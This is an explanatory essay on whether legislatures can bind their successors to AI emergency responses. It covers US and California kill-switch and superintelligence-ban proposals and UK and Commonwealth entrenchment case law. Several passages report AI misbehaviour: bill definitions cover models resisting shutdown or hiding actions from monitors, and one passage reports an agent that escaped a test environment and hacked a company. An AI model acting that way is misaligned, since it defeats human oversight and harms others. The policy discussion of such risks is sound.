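# Can a legislature bind its successors to future AI emergency responses?

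## What would it mean to bind a future legislature to an AI emergency response?

A legislature binds its successors when it passes a law that they cannot repeal, or can repeal only through a harder procedure than they use for ordinary laws. Lawyers call this entrenchment. Most written constitutions are entrenched because amending them takes more than a simple majority, but most ordinary statutes are not.

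The question arises in AI policy because US lawmakers spent much of 2026 drafting rules on when the government may respond to an AI emergency by ordering a company to shut down a model or stopping it from training the next one. These rules start to matter once a dangerous system exists, and by then other people may hold the seats. A successor legislature is the same lawmaking body after a later election, with the same powers and perhaps a different majority. It may not want the response its predecessor chose.

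A statute without an expiry date stays in force after the members who voted for it leave, until a later law repeals or amends it. So a legislature does not have to do anything special for its AI rules to outlast it. But a later majority could vote to remove them, and the legal question is whether anything can block that vote or make it harder to win.

### Triggers and powers

Two laws that address the same danger can leave very different amounts of discretion to the people in office when it arises. A trigger statute requires a specified government response once a specified condition is met, while a discretionary power authorizes an official to act but does not require it. The difference in wording is often a single word, "shall" or "may".

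In practice, a trigger that requires an emergency response binds a later government much more than a power that only permits one. An official who ignores a trigger breaks the law, and a US court can order an agency to take a specific action that a statute requires, but it will rarely review an agency's decision not to use a power. A later government that dislikes a trigger therefore has to repeal it or find a way around it. Entrenching a power would achieve little, because later governments could simply never use it.

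The US government already has some powers over AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls before the end of the month, as Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). No statute required officials to impose or lift the controls.

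Most of the 2026 proposals would add powers of this sort. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a mandatory half and an optional half. Within 90 days of enactment the Secretary of Homeland Security "shall" make rules that require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down. The emergency clause is looser. If the Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, the Secretary "may order" the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. Covered incidents include:

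- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a model down;
- a model's concealment of its capabilities or actions from a monitoring mechanism;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A company that defies an order faces a penalty of up to $20 million a day, but the Secretary faces no penalty for deciding to wait after ten deaths. The Secretary must report to Congress after giving an order, but not after declining to give one.

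The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, goes much further in substance but has the same legal structure. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would also allow CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, to make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep specified levels of human oversight. Emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. The emergency part would grant a power to act, which Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, called "targeted emergency authority" in her office's 2026 release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*.

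Limits on the growth of AI capabilities are aimed at recursive self-improvement, which became a target of legislation in its own right in 2026. The Governor of California's release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes it as a scenario in which an AI model can design its own successor without human input. The fear is that each model would speed up work on the next, and people would lose track of what is happening and then lose control of it. Anyone who takes that risk seriously has a reason to legislate in advance, because the process could move faster than a legislature can pass an ordinary bill.

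The California recommendations would give the state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and "power to cap" the development and use of recursive self-improvement. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the report for including a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Calling it a ban overstates the recommendation as the release words it, because a ban would apply from the day the law took effect, while the state might never use a power to cap.

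One federal proposal tries to settle the matter now. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as summarized by Sanders and Casar, would bar any person or entity from developing or deploying a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Advanced AI development would also stop until a new federal agency is running and has set rules. The ban is not quite a trigger, since it would apply from the start rather than after a particular event. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which is closer to a trigger.

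The sponsors call the ban permanent, but in a statute that means only that the law has no expiry date. A later Congress could lift the ban by the same procedure that created it. The sponsors' summary lists no obstacle to repeal, while the data center moratorium bill contains one in its termination clause, which the Washington Examiner quoted in *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

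So none of the four is a full trigger statute, and three of them leave the central decision to whoever is in office. Frazier and Klaassen (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that it is still unclear who would pull these kill switches, what they would shut off and when using them would be justified.

None of the four is law as of early December 2026. Reps. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, and Lieu was still urging Congress on 6 August to pass it within the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The SAFE AI Act's sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, published an outline on 19 November and the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar unveiled the superintelligence ban on 23 September. An Associated Press report in Fortune,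 *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), described it as unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. That Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed will lapse, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it under a Democratic majority. California has only a set of recommendations, released on 18 November. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes over from Gavin Newsom in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation.

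### Why distrust a later majority?

Legislatures normally leave future decisions to future legislatures, which will know more. A legislature that wants to bind its successors to an AI emergency response needs a reason to think that they will choose badly in an emergency.

Economists call one such reason time inconsistency. In a 1977 paper, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government's best plan today may no longer be its best choice when the time comes to carry it out, even if its goals have not changed and it has learned nothing new. In one of their examples, a government that wants nobody to live on a flood plain announces that it will build no dams there. If people build houses there anyway, the government will want to protect them. People can foresee this, so they build despite the announcement.

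A promised halt to AI training has the same structure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers who believe in the halt prepare for it by testing earlier and securing their systems, and that this preparation is worth 30 to the public. The halt itself adds 5 in safety and loses 10 in research and investment. Today, a halt that everyone believes in is worth 30 + 5 − 10 = 25. When the day comes, developers have either prepared or not, and the halt can't change that. Ordering it would then be worth 5 − 10 = −5, so the government lets training continue. Developers expect this and never prepare, so the public loses the 30. Binding would be pointless if the halt added 15 in safety instead of 5, because a later government would choose to order it anyway.

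Companies face the same difficulty with their own promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, lists pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and argues that none has taken meaningful steps to back them up. This is an advocate's reading, but companies do have an incentive not to follow through.

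A sincere change of mind is a different case. Newsom vetoed a bill with an AI "kill switch" in 2024, then ordered state agencies to work on the idea in September 2026, after a run of incidents with rogue AI systems, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. New events moved him towards more regulation. Public opinion has been moving in the same direction, and Frazier and Klaassen cite a September poll in which half of US adults wanted AI development paused. Lawmakers who act on that mood may reasonably wonder how long it will last, but it is harder to argue that a later majority should be overruled when it has sincerely changed its mind.

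Lobbying is a more concrete reason for distrust. A halt would burden a few very rich companies on a known date, while its benefits would be spread thinly over everyone else. Those companies would push hardest for repeal just as the condition for the halt was close to being met. Developers already try to shape the law, even with no halt in prospect. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill, and thought it could make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

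Foreign competition is another reason a legislature might repeal a halt, because a halt in one country does not stop training in another. A legislator who believes in the halt may still vote to lift it on hearing that a foreign laboratory is a few weeks behind. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would pause too, and many politicians would probably say the same. Sanders and Casar try to address this by committing the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls, but a statute can only direct the government to seek an agreement, not make other countries sign it. Fear of rivals is also the hardest reason for repeal to dismiss as weakness, since the later legislature would know how far ahead the rivals were, while the earlier one could only guess.

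### An example statute

Since none of the current proposals is a full trigger, testing how far a legislature can bind its successors takes an invented one. The example statute has a single operative rule:

*When the evaluator named in this Act certifies that AI does at least 80% of the research work at a developer, the regulator must, within 7 days, halt that developer's training runs above a fixed size for 90 days.*

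A training run is the computation that produces a new model, and the statute would set the size in computing operations. If the evaluator certifies on 1 March, the regulator has until 8 March to give the order. An order given on 8 March lasts until 6 June, after which the developer may resume.

The 80% figure is a stand-in for recursive self-improvement. It is set well below the point where a model designs its successor with no human input, so that the halt begins while people still do part of the work. The statute lets the evaluator decide whether to measure research work by hours of labor, experiments run or lines of code, which could give widely different results. The trigger therefore leaves some discretion, but moves it to an earlier step and, in this case, away from the official who would take the blame for the halt.

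The AI Kill Switch Act shows why somebody has to make the final decision on whether the condition is met. In July 2026 an autonomous agent running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said this happened during an internal evaluation. The bill's list of covered incidents leaves out anything that occurs within "red-teaming or other structured testing". Lawyers could argue for far longer than 7 days about whether that exclusion still applies once a model has escaped from the test.

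### Repeal, circumvention and survival

People who ask whether such a law would "hold" may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers can come apart.

One question is whether a later legislature can repeal the statute. The answer depends on constitutional law, which varies from country to country. The example statute, as written, has no protection against repeal, so a majority could repeal it years before any certificate is issued, or on the third day after one, while the regulator's order is still in draft.

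People can also circumvent the law, which means defeating it without changing its text. A legislature could stop funding the evaluator, or a government could leave the regulator's top post empty. The developer could split one large training run into several that each fall under the size limit, or reclassify some of its research as engineering so that the share done by AI drops to 79%. In each case the statute would still be law but no halt would follow, and a clause forbidding repeal would not prevent this.

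How long such laws last in practice is a separate, empirical question. A statute that any majority could quickly repeal may survive for decades because no party wants to be seen voting against it. Even a rule with formal protection may fall out of use within a few years. The example statute has no history, so the evidence has to come from older triggers, mostly in budget law.

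## Why can the UK Parliament repeal anything an earlier Parliament enacted?

The United Kingdom has no constitutional document that ranks above ordinary Acts of Parliament, so it is the simplest place to test whether a legislature can bind its successors. Under the doctrine of parliamentary sovereignty, which the Oxford jurist A. V. Dicey put in its standard form in 1885, Parliament can make or unmake any law, and no court or other body may set its Acts aside.

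The UK Parliament can unmake any law, including one that forbids its own repeal. If the last section of an Act forbids anyone to repeal the Act, that section is itself only a law, so a later Parliament can repeal it along with the rest of the Act. Cicero reasoned the same way about the law that had driven him into exile. Clodius, who wrote the law, had included sanctions to stop anyone undoing it. In a letter quoted in Wade's *Constitutional Fundamentals* (1980), Cicero wrote that almost every law contains some protection of this kind, and that whoever repeals the law repeals the protection with it.

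Parliaments have still tried to bind their successors. A statute of 1369 declared that any later statute contrary to Magna Carta should be "holden for none". The Acts of Union with Scotland and Ireland promised to preserve the established churches for ever, but Parliament disestablished the Irish one in 1869. So Parliament can pass a law on any subject, but it cannot bind a future Parliament. Alison Young's *Constitutional entrenchment and parliamentary sovereignty* describes this as the only limit on Parliament's power under the traditional doctrine. The limit applies to both the content of later Acts and the procedure for passing them.

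### The slum clearance cases

Two disputes over slum clearance in the 1930s put the rule into case law. The *Acquisition of Land (Assessment of Compensation) Act 1919* set out how to calculate compensation when public authorities took land by compulsion. Section 7(1) provided that any inconsistent provisions in the Act authorizing the purchase "shall cease to have or shall not have effect". The words "cease to have" dealt with Acts already in force, and landowners later argued that "shall not have" covered future Acts.

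Parliament then passed the Housing Act 1925. Section 46 set different rules for slum land, which broadly gave the owner the value of a cleared site and nothing for the buildings on it. The following year, an MP asked the Minister of Health whether he would do anything about the hardship that section 46 was causing (Hansard, 8 July 1926). The 1925 Act did not expressly repeal the 1919 rules, so owners facing clearance could argue that the older, more generous rules still applied.

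In *Vauxhall Estates Ltd v Liverpool Corporation* (1932), property owners argued that an earlier Act prevailed over a later one. Mr Justice Avory answered that no Act can effectively prevent a future Act from interfering with it. If two Acts conflict, the later one repeals the earlier by implication, but only to the extent of the conflict.

The argument reached the Court of Appeal two years later in *Ellen Street Estates v Minister of Health*. According to a 2014 post about the case on the London Law Map blog, the leaseholder of some properties in Stepney expected compensation under the 1919 Act, so he did not object when the minister set out to buy them in 1920. The purchase took years, and the 1925 Act was in force by the time it ended. The owners' lawyers argued that *Vauxhall Estates* was wrong and that section 7(1) had prevented the later rules from taking effect.

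The judges rejected this, and the Divisional Court later quoted their reasoning at length in *Thoburn v Sunderland City Council* (2003). Lord Justice Scrutton said that Parliament can alter an earlier Act either by repealing it expressly or by enacting something clearly inconsistent with it, as section 46 did. Lord Justice Maugham added that Parliament cannot bind itself as to the form of later legislation, and so cannot rule out implied repeal. The 1919 Act had not prescribed any special form, so his remark went further than the case required. Supporters of the "manner and form" theory, which the next section discusses, have never accepted it.

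The inconsistency was enough to repeal section 7(1). Nobody had to show that MPs in 1925 had noticed the section and decided to override it, so a Parliament could repeal an earlier law without realizing it.

### Could Parliament give up its own power?

The derivation from Dicey has a gap. If Parliament can make any law, it should be able to make one that takes away part of its own power, which would leave later Parliaments unable to make some laws. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), compared this with the old puzzle about whether an omnipotent God could make a law that even God could not change.

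Hart pointed out that saying Parliament "can make any law" has two possible meanings. Under continuing sovereignty, every Parliament has the same full power as the first, so the one thing a Parliament cannot do is limit its successors. Under self-embracing sovereignty, a Parliament can permanently limit its own power and that of its successors. Both ideas are coherent, so Hart treated the question of which applies in Britain as one of fact about the rule that judges and officials accept when they decide what counts as law. He thought it clear that they accepted continuing sovereignty.

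William Wade, a Cambridge constitutional lawyer, went further in a 1955 article and argued that no statute could replace that rule with another. Judges obey Acts of Parliament because of a basic rule that they should. An Act cannot be the source of this rule, because the Act would have no authority until the rule existed. Wade concluded that an Act cannot change the rule either. Suppose Parliament tells judges to ignore any future Act that conflicts with a bill of rights, and a later Parliament passes such an Act. The judges now have two conflicting instructions from Parliament and can choose between them only by their own practice, which is to follow the latest.

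Wade listed ways in which the rule might nevertheless change. A revolution could change it. If Parliament respected an entrenched law for 50 or 100 years, a new generation of judges might also come to regard the old doctrine as obsolete. The quickest way, in his view, was to change the oath that judges take on appointment, so that they swore to uphold the entrenched law against later Acts.

Parliament has never tried changing the judges' oath in this way, and a later Parliament could undo the change by prescribing another oath. Wade replied that judges could also swear to ignore any Act changing the oath unless two thirds of Parliament had voted for it. A determined majority would then have to replace all the judges, as William III did after 1688. Wade thought that "a system which will not bend will break", so he did not recommend going that far.

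### What the courts have changed

Parliament created the hardest test of the doctrine when it passed the European Communities Act 1972, which gave European law effect in British courts. Section 2(4) made any enactment "passed or to be passed" subject to European law. This looked like a second attempt to bind later Parliaments, which section 7(1) of the 1919 Act had failed to do. Ministers denied that the 1972 Act bound future Parliaments and quoted Wade's article in support.

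The Merchant Shipping Act 1988 kept fishing vessels off the British register if they belonged to companies incorporated in England but under Spanish control. The companies asked for the rules to be suspended while the European Court of Justice decided whether they broke European law. The House of Lords, then the highest UK court, at first held that it had no power to suspend an Act. The European Court ruled that national courts must have that power. The House of Lords then suspended the rules in *Regina v. Secretary of State for Transport, Ex parte Factortame Ltd* (1990), so the European Communities Act 1972, which gave European law effect in the UK, prevailed over the later Act.

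Lawyers still disagree about why. Many read the case, known as *Factortame*, as proof that the Parliament of 1972 had bound its successors, and Wade came to call it a revolution. Ekins, in *Legislative Freedom in the United Kingdom*, calls this a myth. The government defended the 1988 Act as compatible with European law and never argued that Parliament had meant to defy that law. Lord Bridge read the Act as though it contained a section making it subject to European rights. If Ekins is right, the judges were carrying out the wishes of the Parliaments of both 1972 and 1988.

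Ekins's account fits the later repeal of the 1972 Act better than the idea of a binding law does. The Act was as well protected as any British statute has ever been, yet Parliament repealed it by an ordinary Act, with effect from 31 January 2020.

By then the courts had explained the special treatment of the 1972 Act, in a 2002 judgment that arose from the prosecution of Steven Thoburn, a Sunderland greengrocer. An inspector had obliterated the imperial stamps on his scales in 2000. The Weights and Measures Act 1985 had allowed traders to use pounds or kilograms, but ministers had used a power in the 1972 Act to stop them selling loose goods by the pound. Thoburn's lawyers relied on implied repeal, arguing that the 1985 Act had repealed that power, without saying so, as far as it affected pounds.

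The Divisional Court rejected this on the narrow ground that a power to amend later Acts does not conflict with what a later Act contains. But Lord Justice Laws went on to divide Acts into "ordinary" and "constitutional" ones. An Act is constitutional if it shapes the relationship between citizen and state in some general way, or if it widens or narrows fundamental rights. His examples included Magna Carta, the Human Rights Act 1998 and the 1972 Act. A later Act can repeal a constitutional Act only by express words, or by words so specific that Parliament must have intended the repeal.

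Young illustrates the difference with an imaginary equal pay Act, followed by another Act that pays male firefighters more than female ones. If the equal pay Act is an ordinary statute, the firefighters' Act overrides it. If it is constitutional, the courts will assume that Parliament did not intend the conflict and will keep equal pay in force. But if Parliament adds that the higher pay applies "notwithstanding" the earlier Act, the men get more in either case. The doctrine therefore guards against accidents and careless drafting, and it forces a majority to be open about what it is doing, which may lose it votes. It does not stop a majority that is willing to override the earlier Act expressly.

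Laws said that this protection came from the judges' common law, and that Parliament could not have created it because Parliament "cannot stipulate against implied repeal any more than it can stipulate against express repeal". So a government cannot make its bill a constitutional statute by calling it one. Young notes that it is often unclear how courts decide which Acts qualify.

The Supreme Court, which replaced the House of Lords as the highest court in 2009, has used the idea unevenly. Ekins cites a 2012 case in which Lord Hope said flatly that the Scotland Act 1998 could not be repealed by implication. The Court was much less receptive to the idea in *Allister* (2023), a challenge by unionists to the post-Brexit trading arrangements for Northern Ireland. The Acts of Union of 1800 had put Britain and Ireland "on the same footing" in trade, and the new arrangements arguably did not. According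 to Green (2023), the challengers argued that the Acts of Union were constitutional statutes, which only express or specific words could displace.

The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary* (2023) calls that debate "academic". Section 7A of the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 makes all enactments subject to the withdrawal agreement with the EU, and the Court held that this was a clear enough answer. Yet section 7A suspended part of the Acts of Union, which are among the oldest constitutional statutes, without mentioning them. This seems to require less of Parliament than Laws did. Majewski (2023), in *Re Allister*, asks whether constitutional statutes are finished as a category. The Court left that question undecided.

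Section 7A is now the nearest thing in UK law to a clause that controls later Acts. In 2024, the High Court and the Court of Appeal in Belfast used it against the Legacy Act 2023, which offered conditional immunity to people involved in killings during the Troubles, the decades of violence that ended in 1998. Both courts refused to apply the immunity provisions because the withdrawal agreement forbids any loss of certain rights as a result of Brexit. The UK Supreme Court's official case page, *In the matter of an application by Martina Dillon*, describes the case as the first appeal of its kind.

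On 7 May 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that part of the ruling (Solicitors Journal, *Dillon and others v Secretary of State for Northern Ireland*, 2026). It held that the promises the families relied on were not precise enough for courts to enforce directly, but accepted that some equality directives might still qualify for direct enforcement. Two specialists quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *Dillon ruling legal bulwark against rights diminution* agreed that the Court had left open whether section 7A requires courts to set aside a conflicting Act automatically. Murray (2026), in *Hollowing out Northern Ireland’s Post-Brexit Rights Protections in Re Dillon*, strongly criticises the judgment for depriving a commitment that the government had publicly explained in 2020 of most of its effect.

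Even if the families had won, Parliament could still have repealed section 7A. In 2022 the government introduced a bill stating that parts of it would no longer apply, then dropped the bill after reaching a new deal with the EU. Nothing in the case law suggests that courts would refuse to apply a repeal, apart from remarks by judges in *Jackson* (2005) about extreme cases, such as an Act abolishing judicial review.

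### The example statute at Westminster

Suppose Parliament enacts the example statute, with its 90-day halt once AI does 80% of a developer's research work, without protecting it from repeal. A later Parliament can repeal it in one sentence. In April 2025, Parliament passed an emergency Act on the steel industry in a single day. At that speed, it could repeal the duty before the regulator gave the order. If the regulator has already given the order, the repealing Act should cancel it too, because a repeal does not normally undo what officials have already done under the old law.

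A quick repeal needs both Houses to agree. If the House of Lords refused to pass it, the Commons could usually override the Lords only after about a year, long after the 90 days had ended.

Parliament could also repeal the statute without mentioning it. If a later Act provided that a licensed developer "may continue any training run until its license expires, whatever any regulator orders", a court could not reconcile that with a duty to halt the same run. The later Act would override the duty for licensed developers, but the duty would still apply to everyone else. A vaguer right to "train AI models under license" would probably not repeal anything, because a court could read it as subject to emergency halts.

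The example statute is unlikely to count as constitutional because it regulates large training runs at a few companies, not the general relationship between citizen and state.

A clause saying "No Act may repeal or amend this Act" would not prevent express repeal because, as Cicero pointed out, a later law can repeal the clause too. Under *Ellen Street Estates*, it should not prevent implied repeal either, though a judge might treat it as a reason to read an ambiguous later Act narrowly. A drafter worried about accidental repeal would do better to copy section 7A and make all other enactments subject to the halt. Courts have given effect to such wording for laws that carry out treaties with Europe. It is unsettled whether they would do so for a purely domestic rule about AI, and a later Parliament could still override it in clear words.

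A clause against amendment could still bind ministers. Parliament often gives ministers power to amend Acts by regulation, and *Thoburn* confirms that such a power can extend to Acts passed after it. A minister might therefore be able to raise the 80% threshold without a new Act. But Laws said Parliament may validly prevent such a power from being used to amend an Act. The example statute could therefore require any change to go through Parliament, at least until a later Act gave ministers a new power.

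The clause might also have some political force. Since 2016 the Scotland Act has described the Scottish Parliament as a permanent part of the constitution, to be abolished only if Scottish voters agree. Ekins regards this as a real constitutional commitment but not a legal limit, so Westminster could lawfully abolish the Scottish Parliament without that consent, but would breach the commitment by doing so. The commitment carries weight because Scottish voters and politicians would defend their parliament, and a clause protecting an AI halt would need similar defenders.

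## Can a law require a supermajority or a referendum for its own repeal?

A drafter at Westminster who cannot forbid repeal could try to make it harder, for example by requiring the support of two thirds of MPs or a majority of voters in a referendum. Lawyers call this a manner and form requirement, meaning a rule about how a legislature must pass a law rather than what the law may contain.

Ivor Jennings, a British constitutional lawyer, argued in 1933 that such a rule can bind even a sovereign Parliament. Judges usually recognise a document as an Act of Parliament if the Commons, the Lords and the monarch have all agreed to it. But that test is part of the law, and Parliament can change any law. If Parliament provides that bills on some subject also need approval in a referendum, a bill passed without one never becomes an Act, and a judge who refuses to apply it is following Parliament's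 own definition.

On this theory, Parliament can still pass any law it likes, so long as it follows the required steps. R. F. V. Heuston, who developed the idea in the 1960s, valued it as a guard against the abuse of sovereignty. Michael Gordon, its main recent defender, argues instead on democratic grounds that elected politicians should be free to settle everything, including how they legislate. Supermajority rules are awkward for this argument because they undercut the premise that every vote is worth the same, as Lakin (2018) explains in *The manner and form theory of parliamentary sovereignty*, a review of Gordon's book.

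On the orthodox view, which Wade defended, courts will apply any Act passed in the ordinary way, whatever an earlier Act required. The House of Commons has 650 seats, so 326 MPs are always enough to pass a bill. If a clause requiring a two-thirds majority (434 MPs) for repeal worked, 326 MPs could pass a law that 433 MPs could not later repeal.

Goldsworthy (2021), in *The "manner and form" theory of parliamentary sovereignty*, takes a position between the two. He accepts purely procedural rules, meaning those that leave Parliament able to change the law however and whenever it chooses. A requirement to use particular words in a repealing Act would probably pass this test, since any majority can use the words. A referendum requirement fails because voters can refuse what Parliament wants, and Goldsworthy thinks a supermajority requirement fails too. He argues that if judges and officials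 accepted a referendum requirement as binding, Parliament would be sharing its power with the electorate and would no longer be sovereign in the old sense. He does not call such requirements undesirable.

Procedural requirements can be strict enough to largely decide whether a law is repealed, as an imaginary statute shows. In *The Right Honourable Boris Johnson MP v The Prime Minister*, Loveland (2022) invents an Act to keep the United Kingdom out of the European Union. To repeal it, at least 400 MPs must vote for a bill whose title and single section the Act dictates word for word. The bill must then win 55% of the votes in a referendum in which at least three quarters of registered voters take part. Turnout in the 2016 Brexit referendum was about 72%, which would have been too low. Loveland's fictional Supreme Court unanimously upholds these requirements, but no real UK court has had to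 decide such a case.

### Trethowan, Harris and Ranasinghe

Courts elsewhere in the former British Empire have decided such cases, and three of their rulings dominate the debate.

In 1929 a conservative government in New South Wales expected the next Labor government to abolish the state's upper house, the Legislative Council. The state constitution was an ordinary Act, so the government had Parliament add section 7A, under which the Council could be abolished only if voters approved in a referendum. Section 7A also required a referendum for its own repeal, so that Labor could not first repeal it by simple majority and then abolish the Council with a second bill. Piggott-McKellar (2018), in *Digging for Trouble?*, calls this "double entrenchment".

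Labor won the 1930 election and passed both bills without a referendum. Members of the Council sued to stop the bills from going to the Governor for assent. They won in the High Court of Australia in 1931 and in the final court of appeal, the Privy Council in London, in 1932. The case is known as *Trethowan*, after one of the members.

The Australian judges relied on Britain's Colonial Laws Validity Act 1865, which gave colonial legislatures full power over their own "constitution, powers, and procedure", provided they followed whatever manner and form the law required at the time. New South Wales was still subject to that Act, so its Parliament had to obey section 7A. Saunders and Dziedzic point out in *Parliamentary Sovereignty and Written Constitutions in Comparative Perspective* that Owen Dixon, one of the judges in the majority, thought British courts might one day have to ask a similar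 question about Westminster.

The South Africa Act 1909, the British Act that united the country, protected the voting rights of non-white people in the Cape. The South African Parliament could disqualify voters there because of race only if both Houses sat together and passed the bill by a two-thirds majority. Changing that rule required the same majority. In 1951 the National Party government lacked a two-thirds majority, so it used an ordinary Act to put non-white voters on a separate roll and limit their representation.

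The government argued that Britain had given up its legal supremacy over South Africa in 1931, which left the South African Parliament sovereign and free to ignore the lock. In *Harris v Minister of the Interior* (1952), the country's highest court disagreed. It held that the South Africa Act still defined "Parliament", which on this subject meant the two Houses sitting together and voting by two thirds, so the Houses sitting separately had no power to pass the bill. Saunders and Dziedzic call this way of reconciling sovereignty with a lock a "convenient exercise in sophistry", though it protected voters in the Cape for a few years.

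The government first created a "High Court of Parliament", made up of politicians, to review rulings that struck down legislation, but the judges struck that down as well. In 1955 it used an ordinary Act to enlarge the Senate from 48 members to 89 and change how parties won Senate seats, which gave it two thirds of a joint sitting. Parliament passed the voting law again in 1956, and Saunders and Dziedzic record that the court upheld it in *Collins v Minister of the Interior* (1957). The two-thirds requirement had not stopped an ordinary majority from changing who sat in the Senate.

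The Privy Council enforced another two-thirds rule in *Bribery Commissioner v Ranasinghe* (1965). Under the constitution of Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, an independent commission appointed judges. A bill to amend the constitution needed a certificate from the Speaker that two thirds of all members of the lower house had voted for it. Parliament later let the government choose the members of bribery tribunals, under an Act passed without this certificate. One of these tribunals convicted Ranasinghe. The Privy Council held that the tribunal had no lawful authority, because a legislature "has no power to ignore the conditions of law-making" in the instrument that gives it power. The judges added that this applied whether or not the legislature was sovereign.

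All three legislatures got their powers from a legal document that they had not written alone. In *Trethowan*, the state Parliament devised the lock itself, but a British Act made it binding. In *Ranasinghe*, the lock was part of the constitution that created Ceylon's Parliament. *Harris* comes closest to a sovereign parliament bound by procedure, because Britain no longer had authority over South Africa, but the two-thirds rule still came from the Act that had set up the Parliament. No such document created the Westminster Parliament, so a British judge who follows Wade could accept all three decisions and still refuse to enforce a lock.

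Zhou (2013), in *Revisiting the ‘Manner and Form’ Theory of Parliamentary Sovereignty*, thinks that the reasoning in these cases applies to any legislature with the characteristics of the British one, and that British courts should find the cases persuasive. No UK court has to follow them on this point.

### The remarks in Jackson

The best British material for the theory comes from *Jackson* (2005), a case about fox hunting. The Parliament Act 1911 allowed the Commons to pass most bills without the consent of the Lords after a delay of about two years. In 1949 the Commons used that procedure to shorten the delay to about one year, and in 2004 it used the shorter procedure to ban hunting with dogs. Supporters of hunting argued that the Commons could not use the 1911 procedure to loosen that procedure. The Law Lords, the judges who then sat in the House of Lords, rejected the argument.

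Several of the judges also discussed whether Parliament could make lawmaking harder as well as easier. Lord Steyn thought that Parliament could require a two-thirds vote in both Houses for a particular purpose, and that courts could not disregard the requirement. Lady Hale reasoned that if Parliament could redefine itself to legislate without the Lords, it might well be able to redefine itself to require a special majority or a referendum. Lord Hope took the orthodox view that Parliament cannot entrench an Act, however skilfully it is drafted.

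None of these remarks was needed to decide the case, so they don't bind later courts. Zhou reads the judgments as a whole more boldly, arguing that most of the Law Lords accepted the manner and form theory, explicitly or by implication. But the 1911 Act gave the Commons an extra way of passing laws and left the old way open, so a later Parliament doesn't have to use the new one. A two-thirds clause, by contrast, closes the ordinary route.

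*Jackson* also bears on whether a law can protect itself from repeal. The 1911 Act bars the Commons from using the special procedure for a bill that postpones a general election beyond the legal limit. It does not expressly stop the Commons from first using the procedure to delete that exception and then postponing the election. Several Law Lords thought this two-step route would still be unlawful. They were willing to read into the Act the kind of double lock that New South Wales had written out expressly.

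### Australia's section 6

Australian states now rely on section 6 of the *Australia Act 1986*, a close replacement for the 1865 Act. Under section 6, a state law "respecting the constitution, powers or procedure of the Parliament of the State" has no effect unless that Parliament passes it in the manner and form that its own laws require.

Western Australia tested the rule in 2001. The state's electoral law gave country districts far more seats than their populations justified. Voters in the Perth area were about 74% of the electorate but chose only half of the upper house. Under section 13 of that law, any bill to "amend" it needed an absolute majority in each House, meaning more than half of all members, not just of those voting. The Labor government's bills to make the system more equal won more than half the votes cast in the upper house, but not an absolute majority.

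The government had prepared for this by splitting the reform into two bills. One repealed the old electoral law, and the other put new rules into a different Act. The government's lawyers argued that section 13 covered only bills to "amend" the law and that neither bill did so. Laurence Marquet, the parliamentary clerk who had to send bills to the Governor, asked the courts whether he could lawfully send these two.

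In *Attorney-General (WA) v Marquet* (2003), the High Court of Australia held that the clerk of the Western Australian Parliament could not present two electoral reform bills for royal assent because they had passed without the required absolute majority. The requirement applied to bills to "amend" the existing electoral law, which the judges read to include repealing that law and replacing its contents elsewhere. Both bills changed how voters elected the two Houses, so they concerned the "constitution" of Parliament, and section 6 of the Australia Act 1986 applied. The majority saw no need to decide whether a body with general power can give part of it away, because federal law required the state Parliament to follow the absolute majority rule. The government eventually secured an absolute majority and passed the reform in 2005.

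Section 13 had itself become law by an ordinary vote. Justice Kirby, who dissented in *Marquet*, thought this absurd. He wrote that the majority judges' approach would let a simple majority of legislators require their successors to reach 90% or even 99%. But Piggott-McKellar notes that Australian law does not require a parliament to meet a threshold before imposing it on its successors.

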